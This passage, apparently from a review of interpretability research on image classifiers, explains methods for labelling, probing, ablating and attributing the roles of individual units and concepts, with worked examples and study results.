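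The best method reached an average correlation of only 0.19 between labels and activations, which means that the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16. In a separate automated comparison on ResNet-50, the best method scored 0.24, Network Dissection 0.12 and MILAN 0.09.

These numbers probably understate how good the labels are. Raters made errors about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts, and a label that either fits or doesn't cannot track how strongly a unit responds. But the winning method, Linear Explanations, was the only one in the human study designed to fit the whole range of activations. It can combine concepts, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In the automated comparison, one version's score rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could use about four concepts per unit instead of one. This suggests that much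 of the activation a single label fails to explain comes from the unit responding to other concepts.

Some newer evaluations generate pictures from a label and check whether they activate the unit. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that pictures made from Network Dissection's labels activated the unit 45% of the time, those from MILAN's labels 46%, and those from CLIP-Dissect's up to 58%. Their own method reached 86%, partly because it removes labels that fail this kind of check.

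Such tests also favour labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, every picture made from the label "dalmatian" will activate it, and the test won't show that poodles do too. The results in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) fit this concern. The method uses a language model to propose labels and an image generator to test them, and keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most. Its labels scored 0.95 out of 1 on an AUC test with generated pictures, but their correlation with the activations on real photographs was below 0.1.

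The two LINE numbers measure different things, and even correlations are hard to compare across studies. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 on late units of ResNet-50 in the automated comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, but 0.03 on similar units in the LINE study, which measured the fit between photographs and labels differently. Scores for language models have problems too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule that ignored the explanations scored 0.979 on partly reconstructed test items, while AI models that read the explanations scored 0.838.

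### Reading information from a whole layer

Bau and colleagues found that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but several units may still represent a concept jointly. A probe can detect this. It is a simple classifier that takes all the activations in a layer as its input, while the network itself stays fixed. For a concept such as "striped", a linear probe computes:

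*p*(striped) = σ(*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researcher trains the weights *v* and the bias *b* on images labelled as striped or not, then tests the probe on new images. If the probe classifies these accurately, the layer holds information that separates the two groups.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a probe on each layer of several image classifiers to predict the class. The probes' accuracy rose from each layer to the next. Later layers rearrange the information about the image so that the class is easier to predict from a weighted sum of activations. They cannot add information about the image, since each layer computes its activations from the one before.

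A good probe result means little without a comparison. The pixels already contain all the information the network has about an image, so a complex enough probe could learn to recognise stripes by itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and can compare the result with that of a probe on an untrained network. A probe may also learn something that often appears with the concept, such as grass if most of the striped photographs show animals outdoors.

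Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of many networks and compared their accuracy with the number of object detectors found by Network Dissection. Networks with more detectors tended to support more accurate classifiers. But on some sets of object photographs, a ResNet trained on ImageNet gave the best results, although it had fewer detectors than a ResNet trained on scenes. The number of nameable units in a layer is therefore an imperfect guide to how accurate a classifier trained on that layer will be.

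### Moving layers to a new task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how specific a layer is to the task it was trained on. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, A and B, and trained a network on A. They copied its first few layers, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained only the new layers on B. If the copied layers had learned things specific to A, the new network should do worse on B.

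Freezing layers can itself lower performance, so they needed a control. They copied and froze layers from a network trained on B, then trained new upper layers on B again. Performance dropped when they cut the network in the middle, even though the task had not changed. The lower and upper layers had apparently adapted to each other during the original training in ways that retraining the upper layers could not recover. Any further drop when the copied layers came from A showed how specialised those layers were.

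The first two layers transferred from A to B with almost no loss. Later layers were more specialised, and the loss was greater when one group contained natural things and the other man-made things. When the researchers allowed the copied layers to keep learning, the new network did slightly better than one trained on B from the start.

Zhou and colleagues took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued training it on scenes, and compared the labels of its units before and after. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their label and 117 changed. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. In 109 of the 117 units that changed, the old and new labels had some similarity in shape, texture, colour or type of object.

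A successful transfer shows that new layers can use information from the copied layers, but not that the original upper layers used it.

### Information that is present but not used

In ordinary photographs, texture and shape indicate the same object, so researchers led by Robert Geirhos made pictures in which they conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People mostly classify this picture as a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet often classify it as an elephant. This might suggest that these networks do not register the outline.

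Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by running such pictures through AlexNet and ResNet-50. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the layers to identify either the shape or the texture. The probes identified shape accurately, and in AlexNet's convolutional layers they identified it better than texture. Shape became harder to identify in the layers after those.

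The networks therefore hold information about shape that does not determine their answer when texture conflicts with it. The experiment shows only which cue determines the answer in a conflict, so shape may still contribute when both cues point to the same class.

The same thing can happen with a single unit. In the earlier zebra example, unit B's weight to "zebra" is 0. If B were the only unit in the last layer that responded to stripes, a probe could detect stripes perfectly from that layer, even though stripes had no effect on the zebra score.

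### Concept vectors and TCAV

TCAV tries to measure whether a network uses a concept as well as whether it encodes it. As the SemanticLens researchers point out, linear probes only do the latter. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to the zebra score, a researcher would:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
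2. Train a linear probe to tell them apart from the activations of one layer. Its weights, scaled to a standard length, form the concept vector *v*, which points towards more stripe-like activations.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the gradient *g* of the zebra score, taken for each activation in the layer instead of each pixel.
4. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results: *S* = *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*v*ₙ.

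If *S* is positive, making the activations slightly more stripe-like would raise the zebra score. In a layer with two units, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *g* = (2, −1), then *S* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

If only B responds to stripes, the concept vector points along B. The gradient for B is its weight to "zebra", which is 0, so *S* = 0 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 0. The probe detects the stripes, and TCAV correctly shows that the zebra score does not depend on them. If A responds to stripes too, the probe may give both units equal weight, so *v* = (0.71, 0.71). Since the weights to "zebra" are 2 for A and 0 for B, *S* is about 1.4 and the TCAV score is 1. The zebra score depends on this direction, but the result does not show that only A is responsible.

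Even a meaningless direction can raise a class score for many images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different sets of random photographs, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from those of vectors trained on random photographs alone. They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores broadly matched the results.

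The TCAV score measures how often *S* is positive, not how large it is, so a concept with a tiny effect on every zebra photograph scores the same as one with a large effect. Like the probe, the score can also reflect something that accompanies the concept. If the vector really points towards grass, the score measures the use of grass. A gradient also predicts only the effect of a very small change. Removing the stripes entirely is a large change, which could affect the zebra score quite differently because activations may drop to zero and the ReLUs in later layers may switch on or off.

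## Removing units to see what changes

In ablation, researchers switch off a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero at every position and for every image, and run the test images again with the rest of the network unchanged. They measure the effect of a large change inside the network directly, instead of using a gradient to predict the effect of a small one.

Ablating a unit gives evidence about its role because the effect passes through the unit's outgoing connections and all the later layers. Ablation can therefore distinguish units A and B in the zebra example, which images and labels cannot. It also works for units deep inside a network, even if researchers cannot interpret the outgoing weights.

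### Class selectivity and overall performance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

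For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, *μ*(max), and the average activation across all other classes, *μ*(other). They then computed:

class selectivity = [*μ*(max) − *μ*(other)] / [*μ*(max) + *μ*(other)]

A unit with an average activation of 6 for zebras and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

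The researchers removed the units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage caused by removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428), but this was mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relation in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

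Morcos and colleagues found good evidence that a unit's preference for one class is a poor guide to its overall importance. They also suggested that studying highly selective units, or finding the images that most strongly activate single units, may be misleading, but this goes beyond what they tested. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low even though the pattern it detects is clear. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels, so their experiment does not show whether knowing a unit's pattern helps to explain its role.

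The amount of damage also depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the researchers removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

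### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide a large effect on one of them. If a network has 365 equally common classes and its accuracy on one falls by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit changed accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half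 of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes and only 200 test photographs per class, the worst-hit classes will always include some large drops in accuracy by chance. A control experiment makes chance an unlikely explanation here. Zhou and colleagues re-expressed the layer's activations as random mixtures of units and removed one mixture at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when the researchers removed individual units.

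Like the other study, Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal reduced overall accuracy. But removing more selective units did more harm to the class that suffered most. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which of the 365 classes its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right 38% to 39% of the time on units from two networks that it had not seen. It could reach this accuracy using only measures of how well a unit matched various visual concepts.

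This is some of the best evidence that what a unit responds to helps predict its role in the network. A researcher who knows that a unit detects beds has a reasonable chance of guessing which classes depend on it. But the prediction was wrong for most units, so ablation is still needed even when a unit has a label.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

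### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined ablation with labels from an updated version of Network Dissection. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed performance on the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs, where removing a unit that had ranked highly by chance would do little harm.

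For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, on a test where guessing gives 50%:

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important to "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
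| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because it also shows that the 20 units can preserve most of the performance without the rest of their layer. They still depend on all the earlier layers, which the researchers left intact. The experiment also doesn't establish that the snow unit helps by detecting snow. If the unit also responded to white skies, removing it would eliminate both responses. The claim that the network recognises ski resorts by their snow therefore depends on the unit's label being accurate, as well as on the ablation.

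Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match a visual concept better than units that were important for only one class or none. This fits the objection about wheel detectors, since a unit that detects trees can be easy to label and useful for many kinds of scene without favouring any one class.

Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Its units act before the picture exists, so a unit that is active wherever trees appear may help to produce them, or may merely be active alongside the units that do. The researchers switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a network trained to generate pictures of churches. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Nearly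 half the tree area was left, so other units must also help to produce trees.

They then switched on 20 units that matched doors, at chosen positions in the picture. This usually added a door when the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the surroundings. It almost never added one in a tree or in the sky. The effect of the same activations therefore depended on what else was active, which a single number for a unit's importance leaves out.

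### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but it cannot show whether the network had to develop that way. The later layers adjusted to each unit during training, and they do not readjust when a unit is removed afterwards.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached the question by changing the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

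loss = classification error − *α* × average class selectivity

A positive *α* rewards selective units and a negative *α* penalises them. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without any penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%.

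Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly reduced the ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%. Penalties of the same size did much less harm or even helped, which suggests that the damage didn't come simply from giving the network an additional goal besides classification.

A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective weighted combination in each layer. The average selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best combination hardly changed. This is unsurprising, since these layers have to supply the output layer with information that distinguishes the classes.

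These results show that a network can classify well without strongly class-selective units. They do not contradict the finding about the bed unit, because a network that has such a unit may depend on it even if another network does not need one. Leavitt and Morcos's penalty applied to selectivity for classes, so it did not directly discourage clear detectors for wheels or snow.

Retraining a damaged network also shows that a network can rely on units and still learn to do without most of them. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19 and then resumed training. After one pass through the training images, the share of images with the correct class among the network's five best guesses was within one percentage point of its original level. When they repeated the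 process until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, this share recovered to within four percentage points.

### When a removal causes no damage

It is tempting to infer that a unit has no role if removing it changes nothing. Redundancy makes that inference unsafe. Suppose two units have activations *a* and *b*, and a later unit adds them but cannot exceed 1:

output = min(1, *a* + *b*)

A network can compute this with a ReLU, as 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*). On a photograph where *a* and *b* are both 1, removal has these effects:

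| Removed | *a* + *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 2 | 1 |
| Only *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Only *b* | 1 | 1 |
| Both units | 0 | 0 |

When units *a* and *b* are both active, a researcher who removes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both changes the output completely. The researcher could detect the role of *a* by using a photograph for which *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, because removing *a* would then reduce the output from 1 to 0. If the two units are always active together, no such photograph exists, and the researcher has to remove both.

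Adding up the effects of single removals can also overstate the units' combined effect. If the later unit instead computes min(*a*, *b*), removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0. The two separate reductions add up to 2, but removing both units together reduces the output by only 1. A researcher therefore cannot determine from single removals how much of an output each unit is responsible for.

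Meyes and colleagues found redundancy in a small real network that had 20 units in its first hidden layer and classified 94.6% of handwritten digits correctly. They compared removing pairs of units with removing each unit alone. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of all the sixes, but it classified those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone.

Redundancy may also affect the dispute about class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

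Removing groups of units solves the problem only if researchers choose the right groups. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs and far too many groups of 20 to test. Bau and colleagues chose their groups by ranking units on the damage caused by removing each one alone, which would put both units in the min(1, *a* + *b*) example near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues' step-by-step method has a similar weakness, because neither of the two units looks worth removing at any step. Both studies found important units, but they may have missed others that had a backup.

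Meyes and colleagues instead grouped filters in VGG-19 by the similarity of their weights. Removing a quarter of the filters did far more harm in some layers than in others, and one late layer was almost unaffected. They suggest that other filters duplicate what that layer represents. Similar weights are a sensible guide to redundancy, but units that respond to different patterns, such as the beak and the feathers of a bird, can also compensate for each other's removal.

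Removing a unit can even improve accuracy on a particular class. In the digit network, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points, presumably because the unit had been counting against "five" on some images. The change in overall accuracy does not show this improvement.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) later studied three small convolutional networks in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*. They concluded that the size of a unit's activation, its selectivity and the damage from removing it were each insufficient on their own to establish its importance. The redundancy example supports this conclusion for damage, and units A and B support it for activation size and selectivity.

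### What to put in a unit's place

Removing a unit by setting its activation to zero can damage a network even when the unit carries no information, because the later layers may never have received a zero from it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on every image and a weight of 2 to "zebra". The activation carries no information about the image, and training has adjusted the network's biases to the constant contribution of 10. Setting the unit to zero lowers every zebra score by 10 and may ruin the network's accuracy.

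An alternative is to replace the activation with its average over many images. In this example the average is 5, so nothing changes, which is the right result for a unit whose activation is the same for every image.

Replacing a unit's activation with its average also has problems. A unit that outputs zero on 90% of images and 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with averages did significantly more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting activations to zero. The reason may be that ReLUs often output zero, so the later layers received many zeros during training, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

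A third option is to replace the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image. The unit does take this value in practice, but the value may not fit with the activations around it. If the methods give different results for a unit, the damage depends partly on the replacement, so a single figure for the unit's importance is hard to interpret.

Setting a unit to zero also cannot reveal its role on images where its output is already zero. Suppose a unit responds to spots and has a negative weight to "zebra". On a photograph of a zebra it outputs zero, so ablating it has no effect. On a photograph of a leopard it lowers the zebra score, and removing it might cause the network to classify the leopard as a zebra. An ablation study that tested only photographs of zebras would miss this role.

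### Choosing exemplars by contribution

The images that activate a unit most may show things for which the network makes little use of that unit. Suppose a stripe detector connects to the final layer with a weight of 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "deckchair". Its activation is 9 on a striped deckchair and 5 on a zebra. The deckchair image ranks first by activation, but the unit adds 0 to its "deckchair" score and 10 to the zebra image's "zebra" score, so the zebra image ranks first by contribution.

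*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose such exemplars for units anywhere in a network. The method starts from a class score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units in proportion to what each one added. It then selects the photographs on which the chosen unit receives the largest share. The choice depends on the class, so a unit can have one set of exemplars for "puma" and another for "safe".

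The main example was a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The researchers identified the filters in a late layer of a VGG-16 that contributed most to the "safe" score from the region of the watermark. The photographs that activated these filters most suggested that the filters responded to white strokes. The photographs chosen by contribution showed, more specifically, white strokes that formed written characters. The network was using the filters to detect watermarks, which were common in ImageNet's photographs of safes.

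The exemplars for one of these filters, number 361, included watermarked photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, where the filter contributed to correct answers. It also helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. All these photographs contained similar thin white strokes, which were a legitimate feature of some classes but an accident of the data in others. Achtibat and colleagues therefore warn that deleting such a filter could make the network worse at recognising the classes for which the strokes are a legitimate feature.

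They also used ablation to check how much the watermark mattered. They set the 20 filters that contributed most from the watermark's region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. A large contribution therefore does not prove that an answer depends on a unit, because other evidence may be enough, as in the min(1, *a* + *b*) example.

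Another of their examples is close to a real case of units A and B. Several filters in a VGG-16 responded to buttons and keys, and were active in similar places on the same photographs. Two filters for round buttons contributed positively to "remote control" and negatively to "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse. A fourth contributed little to either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". A researcher who grouped the filters by their activations would probably have called them duplicates.

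Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on people, using two networks, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants judged whether the border had influenced an answer. With the new explanations, they recognised an influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the most successful of the four older methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Each method had only 25 participants, and the older methods showed attribution maps without exemplars. The study therefore supports the new explanations as a whole, but it cannot show that exemplars chosen by contribution are better than those chosen by activation.

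Choosing exemplars by contribution also discards information. If a unit responds strongly to snow but no class uses that response, the exemplars will contain no snow. They show more about how the network uses the unit than exemplars chosen by activation do, but less about what the unit responds to, so a researcher who wants to know both needs both sets.

### Contribution in newer visualisations

Recent methods apply the same idea to synthetic images, but they measure contributions to different things. VITAL measures contributions to the unit under study. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a ResNet50 unit that detects ears. In an earlier layer, one unit was strongly active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activity on the ears contributed to the ear detector. Weighting by contribution kept the background out of the synthetic image. This helps to show what excites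 the ear detector, but not how the network uses it.

For a given photograph, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* picks the six units that contributed most to the predicted class and uses MACO to make an image that excites them together. It measures each unit's contribution with integrated gradients, which add up the unit's effect as all the activations in the layer rise from zero to their actual values.

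The min(1, *a* + *b*) example shows why integrated gradients are better than a plain gradient. When *a* and *b* are both 1, a slight change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. As the two activations rise together from 0, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Integrated gradients therefore give each unit a contribution of 0.5, although this number alone doesn't show that either unit could keep the output at 1 without the other.

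The researchers checked whether the classifier gave their synthetic images the same class as the original photographs:

| Network | Images made from the network's own units | Images made from a sparse autoencoder's features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |

The high scores show that the images preserve much of what leads to the answer. They are weaker evidence that the six units are essential, because the method chose units that raise the class score, so an image that excites them will tend to raise it too. Removing the six units while the network processed the original photograph would test this more directly.

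Contributions computed on a single photograph also miss patterns whose absence matters. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that become active when a particular concept is absent from the image. A picture that maximises such a unit contains as little of the concept as possible, so it cannot show what the concept is. The paper proposes minimising the unit's activation before the ReLU, which makes the concept appear in the picture. The researchers also compute contributions to classes other than the predicted or correct one, because a photograph of the correct class may not contain the concept that would count against that class.

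*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) separates finding important units from picturing what they respond to. Its method, applied to networks that take genetic sequences as input, first uses statistical tests to link clusters of units to groups of outputs. It then adapts Achtibat and colleagues' technique to map the parts of a sequence that contribute to an output through those units. The researchers control the rate of false findings in the tests but claim no such control for the maps, which they call descriptive. The maps cover only selected clusters and the inputs with the largest contributions, and a pattern in them counts as the cause of a difference in the output only if further conditions hold.

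## Searching a trained network for flaws

Accuracy on test images can hide a flaw. If every boat in a dataset is on water, a network that detects only water will classify the boats correctly, both in the training images and in test photographs from the same source. The error appears only when the network is given a different kind of photograph, such as one of a boat on a trailer. Methods of looking for such flaws after training differ mainly in what the researcher has to supply: an image that shows the flaw, the training data, a pool of new photographs, or only the network.

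### Attribution to parts of an image

Attribution takes a network, an image and a class, and produces a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the class score. The simplest map is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Gradient maps are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each map *A*ₖ, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

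Grad-CAM map = max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … + αₙ*A*ₙ)

Units A and B from the zebra example have identical feature maps, but B's weight to "zebra" is 0, so only A's map appears in the Grad-CAM heatmap. Grad-CAM therefore combines where a unit is active with how much its activity affects the score. The heatmap is coarse because the last feature maps in a network such as InceptionV1 have only 7 by 7 positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation.

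Other methods change the image and measure how the score changes. The oldest is Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, now usually called occlusion. In 2017, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi replaced the fixed square with a mask that an optimisation procedure adjusts to find a region that changes the class probability when blurred.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. It hides different combinations of regions, records the scores, and finds a weighted sum that reproduces them. Suppose a photograph shows a wolf in snow, and the "wolf" score is 8 for the whole picture, 7 with the animal hidden, 2 with the snow hidden and 1 with both hidden. The sum is then:

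score = 1 + 1 × (animal visible) + 6 × (snow visible)

The snow contributes six times as much as the animal. A person would recognise this as a flaw, and all these methods rely on a person to make that judgement. They also describe one image at a time, and they show where the evidence is but not what in that region matters.

### Fragile answers, training images and confident errors

An adversarial example, a slightly changed copy of an image that the network classifies differently, shows that an answer is fragile. Changes too small to see can be enough because their effects on the score add up, and the total can outweigh the evidence from the object itself. For example, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15.

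The network's answer therefore depends on details that people ignore. The example does not show which details the network uses on ordinary photographs or which of its units respond to them.

Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, trace an output back to the training images. They estimate how the error on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training. Let *g*(test) and *g*(train) be the gradients of the error on each image with respect to the network's weights, and let *H* be the table of second derivatives of the training error. Then:

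influence = −*g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(train)

In a network with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a second derivative of 6 give an influence of −2 × 3/6 = −1. The negative sign means that giving the training image more weight would reduce the error on the test image. Sorting the training images by influence can bring mislabelled or unusual ones to the top, and Zhang and Zhu mention repairing the training set as one use. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights, so *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, would have about 46 trillion entries, and in practice researchers have to approximate it.

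Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) searched for errors that a network makes with high confidence, which are hard to find because its confidence scores don't flag them. Their method needs a pool of photographs and a person who can label some of them. As Zhang and Zhu describe it, the method sorts the photographs into thousands of groups by their activations, assuming that a well-trained network would keep each group to a single class. It then shows the person random photographs from the groups. The person can discover an unsuspected flaw this way, such as white dogs in a group that the network confidently classifies as "cat", but only if the pool includes photographs of white dogs.

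### Dataset bias in a face classifier

Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, looked for flaws without using test images, because test images may have the same bias as the training set. They trained AlexNet to judge 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick", on face crops from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. When they covered the mouth in one photograph and pasted a different mouth into another, the lipstick scores did not change significantly. Maps of what the network used showed that it relied on other parts of the face.

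Checking every attribute this way, one photograph at a time, would be slow. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the relations between attributes that people expect with those in the network. A smile shows in the mouth and black hair shows in the hair, so the two scores should depend on different activations. If they depend on the same ones, the network has probably learned something that accompanies both attributes in the training photographs. The method has five steps:

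1. For each face and attribute, compute the gradient of the attribute's score for every activation in a chosen layer. For that one face, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the gradients are the weights.
2. Keep only a small set of activations that is enough to reproduce the attribute's scores across the training images, and set the other weights to zero. This gives a list of weights, *v*.
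3. Compare the lists for two attributes *i* and *j* using cosine similarity, *r* = (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)/(‖*v*ᵢ‖ ‖*v*ⱼ‖).
4. Ask people how the two attributes should be related.
5. Measure how far the similarities in the network are from those typical of pairs with the same label.

The similarity is 1 if both attributes use the same activations in the same proportions, about 0 if they use unrelated ones, and −1 if whatever raises one score lowers the other. For example, the lists (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) share one activation and have a similarity of 16/25 = 0.64. Zhang and colleagues used the first convolutional layer, where the feature maps have the finest resolution and the position of each pattern is clearest.

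They labelled 597 of the 780 possible pairs of face attributes. Of these, 549 were unrelated, 18 probably positive, 21 probably negative and 9 definitely negative, such as black hair and blond hair. They assumed that the network had learned most pairs properly, so they took the average and spread of the similarities under each label as the expected distribution, *P*. They compared it with the distribution actually found for a pair, *Q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

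KL = ∫ *P*(*r*) log [*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)] d*r*

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Lipstick and double chin were among the four attributes with the largest divergences, yet the network's error rates on them were only 8.1% and 4.5%, against an average of 11.1%. Anyone who judged the network by accuracy alone would have thought it had learned these two attributes better than most.

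Zhang and colleagues also used the divergences to predict which faces the network would get wrong. If a network wrongly links two attributes, it should make mistakes on faces that have one without the other. For each suspicious pair, the method picked whichever of these two combinations was rarer in the training set. A rival method used only the training labels and ignored the network. The researchers then checked both sets of predictions on test images:

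| Predicted combinations | Drop in accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' method | Drop in accuracy, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, top 5 | 33.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Faces, top 25 | 17.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Scenes, top 40 | 29.7 points | 27.5 points |

For the top five, accuracy fell from 73.8% on ordinary faces to 40.2% on the predicted ones. This is the best evidence for the method because errors on test images do not depend on anyone's opinion about how attributes should be related. For a second network, trained on photographs of scenes, looking inside added little to what the labels already showed.

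In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the labels are enough to predict bias. They trained 70 networks on data they had deliberately biased by removing between a quarter and all of the images in which two chosen attributes disagreed. The divergence usually fell when they removed fewer images, but not in proportion. A small bias linking heavy makeup with pointy noses had a large effect on the network, while a bias linking "male" with oval faces had little. The statistics of a dataset therefore don't reliably predict what a network will learn from it.

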